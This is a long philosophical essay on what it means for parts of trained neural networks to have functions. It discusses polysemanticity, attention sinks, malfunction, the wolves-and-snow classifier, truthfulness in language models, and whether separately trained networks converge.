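Many units in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. The usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has units, so some units have to represent several. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a problem of dividing limited capacity. If this is right, the sharing itself helps to reduce the loss.

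But sharing can also arise by accident when every feature could have had a unit to itself. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a small network that receives one feature at a time, passes it through a layer of units and has to reproduce it. The loss includes a penalty on the total size of the weights. Each feature has a weight to every unit, and if we ignore the other features for now, a positive weight w changes at a rate proportional to

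(1 − S) × w − λ

where S is the sum of the squares of that feature's weights, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6 and 0.2 to two units, and λ is 0.2. Then S is 0.4, so the larger weight grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.16, while the smaller one shrinks at a rate of 0.08. This continues until the feature has only one unit left, usually the one to which it had the largest random weight at the start.

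Two features may happen to start with their largest weights to the same unit. With m units, the probability of this for any given pair is 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also sets off the other's output, and the resulting error drives one of them out. If the signs are opposite, the unit's activation goes up for one feature and down for the other. The network's output rule replaces negative sums with zero, so neither feature disturbs the other and both can stay. With n features, the expected number of pairs that end up sharing a unit is therefore about

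n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2

For 256 features and 256 units, this comes to about 64 pairs. With 4,096 units, or 16 per feature, there would still be about 4. Lecomte and colleagues' experiments over this range matched the prediction well. They also found that noise in the units' activations can lead to accidental sharing, as the penalty can.

The unit's response to each feature grew because it reduced the error on that feature, so by Wright's formula the unit can have two functions. It is an accident that the same unit has both. Similarly, the job of McClamrock's carburettor screw explains why the screw is there but not how many threads it has. On the causal-role account, the unit also has two functions, one in reproducing each feature. The overlap itself has a function only if an analysis of something the network does has to cite it.

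*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a unit's mixed responses don't reveal which explanation is correct. Recovering more features from a layer's activations than the layer has units would be stronger evidence of limited capacity. Widening the layer could also help, because sharing caused only by a shortage of units should stop once there is room for every feature, while accidental sharing should just become rarer.

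Accidental sharing of this kind also depends on the two features never occurring together. If both occurred in the same input, the unit's positive and negative responses would cancel, and the network would reproduce neither feature. If researchers added such inputs to the training data and the sharing disappeared, this would suggest that it had persisted only because it did no harm.

### Units that respond to one class

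Class-selective units look much more useful than units with accidental combinations of responses, because a network that has to tell zebras from horses would seem to need some units that respond to zebras. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether class selectivity is useful by penalising or rewarding it during training.

| Change to class selectivity | Network and images | Effect on test accuracy |
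|---|---|---|
| Reduced | ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Rose by over 2% |
| Reduced by a factor of 2.5 | ResNet20, CIFAR10 | None |
| Reduced nearly to zero | ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Fell by about 2% |
| Increased | All networks and image sets tested | Fell significantly |

In Ranadive's experiments, by contrast, suppressing class-selective units from the start made training less successful. The two results may be compatible if some selectivity helps and too much does harm, since Leavitt and Morcos also found that removing nearly all of it hurt performance.

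If a network trained under a penalty on class selectivity can still do the task, that doesn't show that most class selectivity is a by-product. The network may have developed another way to do the task, and the existence of a substitute doesn't show that the usual way contributes nothing. Millikan raises a related difficulty about organisms. A squirrel runs in zigzags when it flees. Whether it would survive as often if it didn't depends on what it would do instead, and nothing about the actual squirrel determines that. Researchers can train a network and see what it does instead, but they learn only how ordinary selectivity compares with whatever the penalty produced.

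The rise in accuracy for ResNet18 is harder to explain by a substitute that is merely as good, but it doesn't show that the selectivity was useless during ordinary training. Gradient descent reduces the loss on the training images, whereas test accuracy is measured on images the network hasn't seen. Selective units might reduce the training loss but lower test accuracy, for example by making it easier to memorise the training images. They would then be there because they helped in training, even though the network would classify new images more accurately without them.

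Researchers could test whether zebra units form because they help to distinguish zebras from horses by keeping all the photographs but giving both animals the same label. Units could still respond to zebras alone, but telling the two animals apart would no longer reduce the loss. If units selective for zebras over horses formed just as often, helping to make that distinction couldn't be the reason they form. A follower of Cummins needs an analysis of how the ordinary network classifies images, rather than this experiment. That analysis may well cite a unit's weaker responses to other classes as well as its strong response to one.

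### Attention sinks

Attention heads in language models often put most of their weight on the first token of the text, even when that token isn't particularly relevant. Researchers call this an attention sink. One proposed explanation is based on how heads calculate their weights, and the other on what the sink does for the model.

A head gives each position a score s and converts the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

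weight of position i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … )

The weights always add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens, none of them relevant, and each gets a score of 0. Each then gets a weight of 0.1, and the head passes on a blend of ten irrelevant tokens. If the first token has a score of 5 instead, it gets about 94 per cent of the weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the values a head copies from the first token are much smaller than those it copies from other tokens, so a head that attends to the first token adds very little. The head can still respond to a relevant token, since one with a score of 10 would get over 99 per cent of the weight. This would explain why induction heads often attend to the first token when the current token hasn't appeared before.

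Gu and colleagues attribute sinks at least partly to the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. When they replaced softmax with a rule without this requirement, sinks didn't form in models with up to a billion parameters. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help models avoid over-mixing. Each layer of attention blends information from different positions, and after many layers the activations at those positions can become too similar to be useful. A head that attends mainly to the first token blends in little information from other positions.

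The two explanations are compatible because softmax alone isn't enough to produce a sink. It makes the weights add up to 1, but they could all be equal. Softmax explains why a head with nothing to copy needs somewhere to put its attention, and over-mixing may explain why that attention is better put on a token that contributes little. Similarly, a freshwater protozoan needs a vacuole because water keeps entering the cell, which is consistent with the vacuole expelling that water. Xiangming Gu, the first author of the softmax paper, also co-wrote the over-mixing paper.

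If Barbero and colleagues are right about what sinks do, a sink has a function on the causal-role account, relative to the model's capacity to keep positions distinct. An etiological account also needs evidence that sinks form because of this benefit. The experiment that replaced softmax is suggestive, but it changed how every head distributes its attention, not only the benefit of having a sink. A better test would keep softmax and give each head another way to add nothing, such as a gate that can turn its output down. The head could still attend to the first token but would gain little by doing so. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites work on gated attention that describes the resulting models as free of attention sinks, as we would expect if sinks form because they let a head add nothing.

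The same paper cites an argument that sinks are provably necessary in softmax transformers, with evidence from tasks in which the model should respond only to a trigger. Such a proof would resemble Nagel's account of chlorophyll. It would give reason to expect sinks in any softmax model that does the task, but would not explain how training produced them.

A successful experiment with gates also wouldn't show that sinks prevent harm from over-mixing, the build-up of blending over many layers. Adding irrelevant information could raise the loss even in a model with a single attention layer, which blends positions only once. Researchers could compare otherwise similar models of different depths. If sinks were just as strong in the one-layer model, preventing over-mixing couldn't be the main reason they form.

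## What is a learned component supposed to do, and when does it malfunction?

Even a full explanation of why attention sinks form wouldn't tell us whether a head without one is malfunctioning. For that we need a standard for what the head should do, and many philosophers expect a theory of function to supply one. Under the simple definition in *Functions, malfunctioning, and negative causation* (2018), a thing whose function is to do F malfunctions if and only if it does not do F although it should. On this definition, no component could malfunction if its function were simply whatever it does.

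Many philosophers also use functions to explain how an internal state can be wrong about something. When a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, we want to say it mistook the dirt for a fly. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) gives the usual justification, which is that evolution gave the frog's eyes, brain and tongue the function of catching flies. Without such a function, we could say only that the frog snaps at both flies and dirt. Likewise, suppose a unit in a network responds to most faces and to some clocks. To call its response to a clock a mistake, we have to assume that the unit is for detecting faces and not round things with marks on them.

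### Can a component fail on Cummins's account?

Formula (9) seems to rule out malfunction, because condition (i) requires that the component can do its job. Millikan considers this a flaw in the formula, but Cummins accepts it. Some of his followers add that when we call a heart defective, we are only projecting our own wishes onto it.

Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, thinks both sides have overlooked an ambiguity in "can". A doctor who calls a failing heart curable means that it can pump efficiently with treatment. When she diagnoses heart failure, she means that it can't do so without treatment, so the two claims are consistent. Conley also imagines a rocket that is ready to launch except for its empty tank. When a supervisor asks whether it can launch, an engineer says yes, because they only have to fill the tank and press the button. But when a villain runs for the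 button, the supervisor is relieved that the rocket can't launch.

In Conley's model, a capacity depends on a list of conditions. Some are triggers, such as pressing the button, and others must already be met, such as having fuel. Moving a condition from one group to the other gives a closely related capacity, and Conley argues that a functional analysis explains the whole family of these capacities. A heart that pumps efficiently only when medication restores its strength still satisfies formula (9), because the circulation depends on its pumping in the same way. It is dysfunctional because it needs all the triggers that a normal heart needs and at least one more.

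The earlier edge detector subtracted the left pixel from the right one. Suppose a fault in the stored file sets the left weight to 0. The detector now responds as strongly to the bright surface as to the edge, and the network's output is about 1 for both. On Conley's view, the detector still has the function of signalling edges, because it can do so once someone restores the weight. The original analysis explains what went wrong and how to repair it.

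However, any unit with the same two inputs can signal edges with the right weights. An untrained unit would then count as a malfunctioning edge detector, and equally as a malfunctioning detector of other things. Anatomy limits what treatment can make a liver do, but new weights can give a unit a completely different job. Conley's model avoids this result only if we specify which capacity is normal, and he deliberately leaves that open, listing statistics, evolutionary history and designers' intentions among the options. For the damaged file, the obvious choice is the capacity the detector had before the fault. This choice relies on the detector's history, but Conley thinks one can add a historical requirement to Cummins's definition without giving up his view of what functions explain.

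Conley also argues that scientists need the notion of dysfunction. Biologists disable genes to learn what they do, and the function of a backup system is to take over when the main one fails. Ablating a network component is much like disabling a gene, and the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are much like a biological backup system. But we can say that a backup head moves the name when the name movers' output is missing, without adding that the name movers should have supplied that output.

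In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that explanations of how bodies and brains work use both a minimal notion of function and a notion of normal or proper function, and that neither is the one Cummins originally defined. She thinks normal functions can be important in these explanations even if they depend on past selection and so have no causal effect themselves. This view is appealing because it fits how people read anatomy textbooks. A reader with a leaking heart valve doesn't conclude that a textbook is wrong to describe the human heart as having valves that close.

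Papers on induction heads describe how such heads work in general, as a textbook describes the heart. But hearts belong to one type because of their ancestry and their place in the body. The fifth head in the second layer of one network has no such connection to the fifth head in the second layer of another, because the random starting weights help determine which function each head learns. If a head scores 0.3 on the attention test for induction heads, where strong ones score above 0.8, it could be a poor induction head or a good head of some other kind, and looking at the same position in other networks won't tell us which. The idea of normal function is therefore easier to apply to damage in a trained network, which can be compared with an intact copy, than to the way a component turned out in training.

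A component can also fail to do its job without malfunctioning. A stomach may stop digesting because of poison or because its owner is exercising hard, but it is dysfunctional only in the first case. Conley therefore includes the absence of hard exercise among the conditions for normal digestion. Similarly, an induction head that has nothing to copy is not malfunctioning, because its normal conditions include having something to copy.

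### Wolves and snow

So far, we have assumed that we know which of a component's effects is its function. A hypothetical classifier shows why this can be hard to decide. Its developers train it on 1,000 pictures of wolves, 950 of them with snow, and 1,000 pictures of dogs, 50 of them with snow. The output should be 1 for a wolf and 0 for a dog. One unit's activation is 1 if the picture contains snow and 0 otherwise, and the network's output is a constant b plus v times that activation.

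If the unit's response to snow stays the same and the loss is half the squared error, training brings b to 0.05 and v to 0.9. The output is then 0.95 for pictures with snow and 0.05 for the rest. If we count any output above 0.5 as "wolf", the network classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures correctly. When we show it a wolf on grass, the unit doesn't activate and the network classifies the picture as "dog". Whether the unit has failed depends on what it is supposed to do.

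| What happens | If its function is to signal snow | If its function is to signal wolves |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is silent before a wolf on grass | Correct | Mistake |
| The unit is active for a dog in snow | Correct | Mistake |
| A fault silences the unit before a wolf in snow | Mistake | Mistake |

On Cummins's account, the unit's function is to signal snow. We cannot explain how the network gets 1,900 pictures right without citing the unit's response to snow, and the unit has no general capacity to respond to wolves. The unit is therefore not malfunctioning when it stays inactive for a picture of a wolf on grass. The network makes a mistake by its developers' standard because the unit is working as usual.

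An etiological theorist looks instead for the effect that training favoured. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) explains how Shea's theory applies to frogs. A frog snaps at any little black flying thing, but this habit stabilised because those things were usually flies, or usually nutritious, so a frog that catches something else has failed. By the same reasoning, the snow unit came to influence the output because pictures with snow usually showed wolves. If snow had been equally common in both sets of pictures, v would have ended up at 0. This suggests that the unit's function is to signal wolves, and that it makes a mistake when it stays inactive for a picture of a wolf on grass.

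The individual updates don't clearly support that answer. Suppose training can also change the unit's incoming weights. For a dog in snow, the unit is active and the output is too high, so training lowers v and weakens the unit's response. For a wolf on grass, the output is too low, but the unit's activation is zero, so training on this picture doesn't change v. If the unit replaces negative sums with zero and its sum is well below zero, a small change in its incoming weights wouldn't affect the output either, so training leaves those weights unchanged too. Training therefore corrects the unit for responding to dogs in snow but never for missing wolves on grass. Some networks use smoother rules, under which the wolf picture would change the weights slightly, but it would be strange if this choice of rule determined what the unit is supposed to do.

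*Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024) defends a version of the selected-effects account on which functions are dispositions that selection favoured, and a trait is dysfunctional because it lacks a disposition it was selected for. If we count training as selection, this version also implies that the unit's function is to respond to snow. The unit never had a disposition to respond to wolves on grass, so training can't have selected it for that. It still has its disposition to respond to snow, so it isn't dysfunctional.

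The unit can work properly and still be badly suited to where people use it. *A domino theory of disease* (2024) distinguishes biological dysfunctions from environmental mismatches. Suppose someone uses the classifier in a summer park where 900 out of 1,000 wolves are standing on grass. The unit responds to only 100 of the 1,000, compared with 950 in training. Nothing inside the unit has changed, so this is a mismatch. But the mismatch doesn't fully explain the network's trouble with grass, since the network also misclassified the 50 wolves on grass in its training pictures.

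For explaining the network, it may not matter much whether we say the unit's function is to signal snow or wolves. The unit responds to snow, and it influences the output because 95 per cent of the snowy training pictures showed wolves. Anyone who knows both facts can predict the mistakes on grass and work out which pictures to add to the training set. Appealing to deployment functions doesn't change this, since the developers want to recognise wolves but the unit contributes by signalling snow. The choice does matter to philosophers who use functions to explain misrepresentation, because they have to decide whether the unit's activity means "snow" or "wolf".

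### Predicting text or tracking the world?

Language models raise a similar problem, because the most likely continuation of a text isn't always true. In a body of text, "the capital of Australia is" might continue with "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and with "Canberra", the right answer, 40 per cent of the time. A model that gives the two words exactly these probabilities has an average loss of about 0.67. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 has an average loss of about 1.42. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would therefore push the second model towards the first model's probabilities and make it less truthful.

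Williams argues that pre-training penalises many errors of meaning, such as false statements, but only because they are also unlikely. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" then names the wrong capital, even though it correctly predicts what people write. Williams thinks that a system's task depends on which outcomes feedback stabilised, as in Shea's account of task functions, so he concludes that the task of a purely pre-trained model is to produce probable text.

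Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask what it would take for a language model's internal states to be about things in the world. They think senses are neither necessary nor sufficient. Most people have never come into contact with enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. They also imagine a model that learns to predict the next moment in recordings of what people see, hear and do, which, like a language model, would have no direct contact with the world.

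The theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on also require a model to have a function that involves the world. A proximate function, such as snapping at small dark things, serves an ultimate function, such as getting food. Grindrod says that Coelho Mollo and Millière treat predicting the next token as a proximate task, and hold that a model can acquire a standard of correctness that goes beyond it. Their main example is fine-tuning from human feedback, in which people may judge whether answers are true. According to Grindrod, they also suggest that a worked example in a prompt may set a standard for the model's answer, and that a model may learn the standards of a particular activity, such as the rules of tic-tac-toe, from its training text.

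Grindrod agrees that pre-training alone doesn't give a model such a function, since a model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But he doubts that fine-tuning separates models with meaningful states from models without them, because he considers it a relatively marginal procedure and notes that GPT-3 was impressive without it. He prefers to explain the meaning of a model's output with theories of language on which its words can be meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists.

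Grindrod's objection seems weak for the model as a whole. On a historical theory, the model's function depends on what the feedback responded to, not on how much training it involved. Williams argues that human feedback counts against false answers because they are false. The objection is more convincing for components, because if pre-training built a component and fine-tuning hardly changed it, feedback about truth doesn't explain why the component is there.

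The snow problem also arises with human feedback. Raters approve of answers that they believe, so if most of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". When raters are well informed, training favours answers that are both true and believed, so it is unclear whether the model's function is to give true answers or answers that raters believe.

Even if the model as a whole is supposed to give true answers, not every part of it has to represent something. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a low credit score. She asks what the output of one unit in the middle of the network, 13,483, means. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself, and that only the network as a whole provides information. If the bank is right, the unit can't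 misrepresent her, even if her score is wrong.

Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on language models that answer questions about capitals. At certain layers, these models add a particular list of numbers to their activations, which changes "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while a model was processing other countries, the right capital often became more likely, although there was no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Adding the list is therefore a good candidate for a component's job. But the component could be tracking which city is a country's capital, or only which city's name usually follows the country's name.

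A component could do the first of these jobs even in a purely pre-trained model. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first work out the real capital and then move its answer away from it. The model's task would be to predict text, and the component would help by tracking the world.

To decide between the two possibilities, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations so that the relations among them match either the real world or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. For a purely pre-trained model, better performance means predicting text better, even where the text is false. In an existing experiment close to this, researchers moved activations away from the ones that matched a city's true location, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. However, the researchers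 measured success by whether the answers were true, although the models had only learned to predict text, and they didn't test the match with the statistics of text.

### Old components with new jobs

Suppose pre-training produced a component that maps countries to their capitals because this helped to predict text. The developers then fine-tune the model on feedback about whether its answers are true, and the component helps it to answer correctly. On Cummins's account, the component has a new function as soon as an adequate analysis of how the model answers truthfully has to cite it, even if none of the component's weights have changed. It also keeps its old function relative to predicting text, as long as the model can still predict text.

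On an etiological account, the answer depends on what fine-tuning did. If it changed only the later weights that use the component, it recruited the component in Dretske's sense, and the new job doesn't explain the component's own weights. If fine-tuning also adjusted the component's weights according to how the component affected the rated answers, the new job helps explain its present form. Even if the component needed no adjustment, the new job may help explain why weight decay, if the developers used it, hasn't shrunk the component's weights.

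A component with a new job may also seem to fail at it. Suppose the fine-tuned model still gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, because the component learned from text in which "Sydney" was the more likely word. The component is doing what pre-training shaped it to do, but it isn't helping the model give true answers. Restoring an old weight could repair the damaged edge detector, but restoring an earlier version of this component wouldn't help, because it has never produced "Canberra". It seems better to say that fine-tuning hasn't yet fitted the component to its new job than that the component is malfunctioning.

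Researchers could test how far the new job explains the component by fine-tuning two copies of the model, one with feedback on questions about capitals and one without. If the component ended up the same in both, that feedback would explain neither its form nor its survival. If it weakened only in the copy without the feedback, it would have survived in the other partly because it helped answer those questions.

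## Can the training objective explain a network without functions for its components?

Experiments like these explain one component at a time, and a large network has far more components than anyone could test. Some researchers prefer to explain a network by the objective, data, architecture and learning rule its engineers chose, without assigning functions to its components.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) support this approach in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by pointing out that the training can be described much more briefly than the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog.

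Lillicrap and Kording think a network's weights are hard to summarise because most of the information in them comes from the world. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go that well. We also can't derive from a few principles such facts as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording say that researchers cannot readily compress networks trained on ImageNet to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. They add that the training set-up is more useful to know than the weights, because an engineer can alter it to build a network for another task.

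This is a good argument against expecting a short description of everything a network does, but it is weaker against functional explanations of particular parts, since the induction circuit can be described in three steps. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find a compact way to describe trained networks. We also can't always tell from the training set-up alone how the finished network works. In the wolf example, we can guess from the training pictures that the classifier relies on snow, but a network trained on the same pictures might have relied on the shape of the ears instead.

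### Changing the task

An objective can explain more when researchers compare it with other objectives. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, point out that neuroscientists ask how brains perform tasks more often than why brains work the way they do. They recommend training networks on a task that people perform and checking whether the networks develop the same features as people. If so, those features may result from getting good at that task.

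For example, human brains process faces and other objects in partly separate areas. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment by Dobs and colleagues on whether this separation has a computational reason or is an accident of evolution. They trained two networks with the same architecture, one to categorise faces and the other to categorise objects. Each network did better than the other on the task it was trained for. The features that suit one task are therefore less suitable for the other, so a brain that does both could benefit from processing faces and other objects separately. But as Cummins would point out, showing that separation would be useful doesn't show that this is why brains have it.

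The same method can explain a feature that has no use. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) asked why people see faces in inanimate objects. They trained networks on different combinations of face and object tasks and compared them with people's behaviour and brain activity. Their results support the hypothesis that the effect comes from optimising a system to recognise both faces and objects. On this explanation, seeing a face in a handbag doesn't need a function, because it can be a by-product of two useful abilities.

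Comparisons with untrained networks help separate the effects of the objective from those of the architecture. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested networks for well-known effects in human vision. Networks with random weights already showed the global advantage effect, in which the overall shape of a figure has more influence than its details, so training to recognise objects can't explain its origin. Other effects appeared only after this training, including the Thatcher effect, in which people overlook upside-down eyes and mouths if the whole face is upside down. Some, such as the way people process three-dimensional shape, were absent even after training on object recognition.

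### Hard tasks have fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can do it, so any two networks that succeed are more likely to be similar. They call this the contravariance principle. If it holds, a feature found in one network trained on a hard task is less likely to be a fluke.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn a version of this idea into theorems. They measure how hard a task is for a layer by the smallest number m of units that the layer has to use. For a unit that replaces negative sums with zero, being used means that the task's inputs push its sum both above and below zero and that the next layer depends on the result. Suppose that a linear map converts one network's sums into the other's exactly, both at this layer and at the next. If the layer has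 d units, then

share of units with a counterpart in the other network ≥ m/d

A counterpart is a unit whose sum differs only by a constant factor. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 of them, at least 80 have counterparts.

According to a second theorem, when two minimal networks match at a late layer, the match almost always extends back through the earlier layers. A network is minimal, roughly, if no unit duplicates the work of others. The earlier two-unit network was not minimal, because one unit could have done the whole job. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains are close enough to minimal. They also leave open whether training tends to produce the rare exceptions to the theorem, though they see no immediate reason to think it does.

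### Explaining a network by its history

The theorems compare finished networks and leave out how training produced them. Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who study only the finished network risk telling "just-so stories". Europeans once thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable. Without considering how cuckoos evolved, it was hard to see that the bird was being tricked. A feature of a network may likewise be left over from early training or a side effect that never mattered.

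Saphra gives an example from her own research, in which she and her co-authors trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped the models in different regions, but one cluster might have contained slower models that would eventually have joined the other. They couldn't tell which was true from the finished models, so they looked at checkpoints saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

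Saphra doesn't claim that watching training is always necessary or enough. People knew that hearts pump blood before they knew about evolution, and she says that causal claims need interventions. Networks are well suited to such experiments because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, researchers can replicate and manipulate their training histories, which they can't do with brains.

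These approaches are easier to compare using a distinction that the zoologist Niko Tinbergen drew in 1963 between four questions we can ask about an animal's behaviour. One of his examples was the black-headed gull's habit of removing broken eggshells from its nest after the chicks hatch.

| Question | For the gull | For an induction head | What answers it for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What makes the gull pick up a shell? | How does the head help to continue a repeated sequence? | An analysis of the kind Cummins describes |
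| Survival value | How does removing shells protect the chicks? | How does copying lower the loss? | The objective and the data |
| Development | How does the behaviour develop in one gull? | How did the head form in this training run? | The training history |
| Evolution | How did the behaviour arise in the gull's ancestors? | Did the head come from an earlier model? | The history of copying and fine-tuning |

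When Kanwisher and colleagues ask "why", they are mainly asking about survival value. Lillicrap and Kording recommend asking how a brain learns to work instead of how it works, which replaces the question about mechanism with the one about development. That may be good advice about where to spend effort, but explaining how something developed doesn't explain how it works. The question about evolution hardly applies to an induction head in a network trained from random weights, since the head has no ancestors. Survival value and development are more closely connected in a network than in a gull. Whether removing eggshells protects a gull's chicks need not affect how the behaviour develops in that gull, whereas the effect of copying on the loss changes the head's weights during training.

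### Do separate networks find the same solution?

If the objective, data, architecture and learning rule explain a network's components, networks that share all four should develop similar components from different random starting weights. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested this on networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, a task simple enough for them to work out the network's whole algorithm. One group consists of the numbers 0 to 112, combined by adding them and wrapping around to 0 after 112. Another consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after the other.

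The networks learned to represent each element as a grid of numbers, called a matrix, and to multiply the matrices. On a clock with n hours, each matrix stands for a rotation, and the network gives every possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

where k is a whole number that sets how far each hour turns the rotation. The right answer always gets the highest possible score, which is 2. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. With k = 1, the wrong answer 3 scores about 1.73, and with k = 5 it scores about −1.73. Either value of k gives the right answer, and a network can also use both and add the scores.

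Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination. All the networks used this general method, but they differed in which kinds of matrix they used (which corresponds to the choice of k for the clock), how many kinds they used, and the order in which they learned them. The researchers call the shared method evidence for weak universality and the differences evidence against strong universality, the view that the same circuits would appear every time.

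The differences were not completely random. In 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, the networks could learn six kinds of matrix. They learned two of these most often and never learned one of the others. However, the objective doesn't fully explain this pattern. The networks learned a kind called "standard" more often than a similar one called "standard-sign", although "standard-sign" performs better for the same total size of weights, so the weight decay used in training should have favoured it. The learning rule or the starting weights must explain why the networks learned it less often.

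Later results are also mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) of recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each step. Harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar, even as their weights became more different. The contravariance principle predicts this, since many sets of weights can carry out the same computation. Yamins and Nayebi also cite a comparison of several dozen language models, in which layers at similar relative depths tended to organise information in similar ways. This is evidence that the models broadly resemble each other, but not that their individual components match.

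Other recurrent networks are less uniform. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions to several tasks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures in networks trained on the same task with the same loss, though one group of units remained relatively independent of the rest in most runs.

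Even when networks converge on the same kind of solution, the task may not require that solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains a series of networks on a task and penalises each one for activity that resembles that of the earlier ones. The usual solutions store information in stable states, to which the network returns after small disturbances. The penalised networks stored the information in patterns of activity that changed over time, and they sometimes did better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions that weren't part of training. The tasks therefore allowed solutions that ordinary training tends to miss, so the usual convergence depends partly on the learning rule.

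### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give a more extreme example of networks that do the same thing in different ways. Each of their networks draws a single picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Because the inputs are positions, each unit's responses also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up the final image.

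One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing parents for the next generation from 15 candidates. The process had no fixed target, but it produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

The two pictures looked the same, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appeared in early layers, and both sides of the skull depended on the same units. Changing a single weight could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network had no symmetry until its final layer, and changing its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call its structure fractured, because separate parts handle what one part could, and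 entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

This shows that what a network does, even together with its architecture, doesn't determine how it works. It is weaker evidence against an explanation that also includes the learning rule, because the two networks came from different kinds of search. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other pictures, gradient descent again produced disorganised networks, so it may be fairly consistent in the kind of network it produces. Drawing one picture is also a very small task, and a fractured network is unlikely to be minimal in the sense that Yamins and Nayebi's theorem requires.

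The example shows why explaining the output can't replace functional analysis. An analysis of how the evolved network draws a skull can cite a component that controls the mouth. The same analysis would be false of the trained network, even though both networks draw the same mouth. Nobody could discover this difference from the picture, and knowing that one network was trained by gradient descent would at most suggest it.

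### Some head or this head?

A training objective is most useful for explaining why a network contains some component that does a particular job. Copying lowers the loss on ordinary text, so we can expect a transformer with at least two layers to develop induction heads. The architecture also explains why they aren't in the first layer.

But the objective can't explain why one head in a layer became an induction head and its neighbour did not. If we swap two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, the network computes the same outputs and has the same loss. Sixteen heads can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders, and nothing in the objective, the data, the architecture or the learning rule favours one order over another. If we swapped the two heads' starting weights before training and kept everything else the same, each head would end up with the other's job. As with the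 two units, the explanation of why this head does the job has to include its starting weights.

This limit applies even if every training run produces the same set of components. Under Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, a unit has a counterpart somewhere in the other network's layer, but not necessarily in the same position.

The objective also can't explain why a component is present without mentioning what the component does. If we say that a model has induction heads because it learned to predict text, we leave out that partly formed heads improved the predictions by copying, which led training to strengthen those heads.
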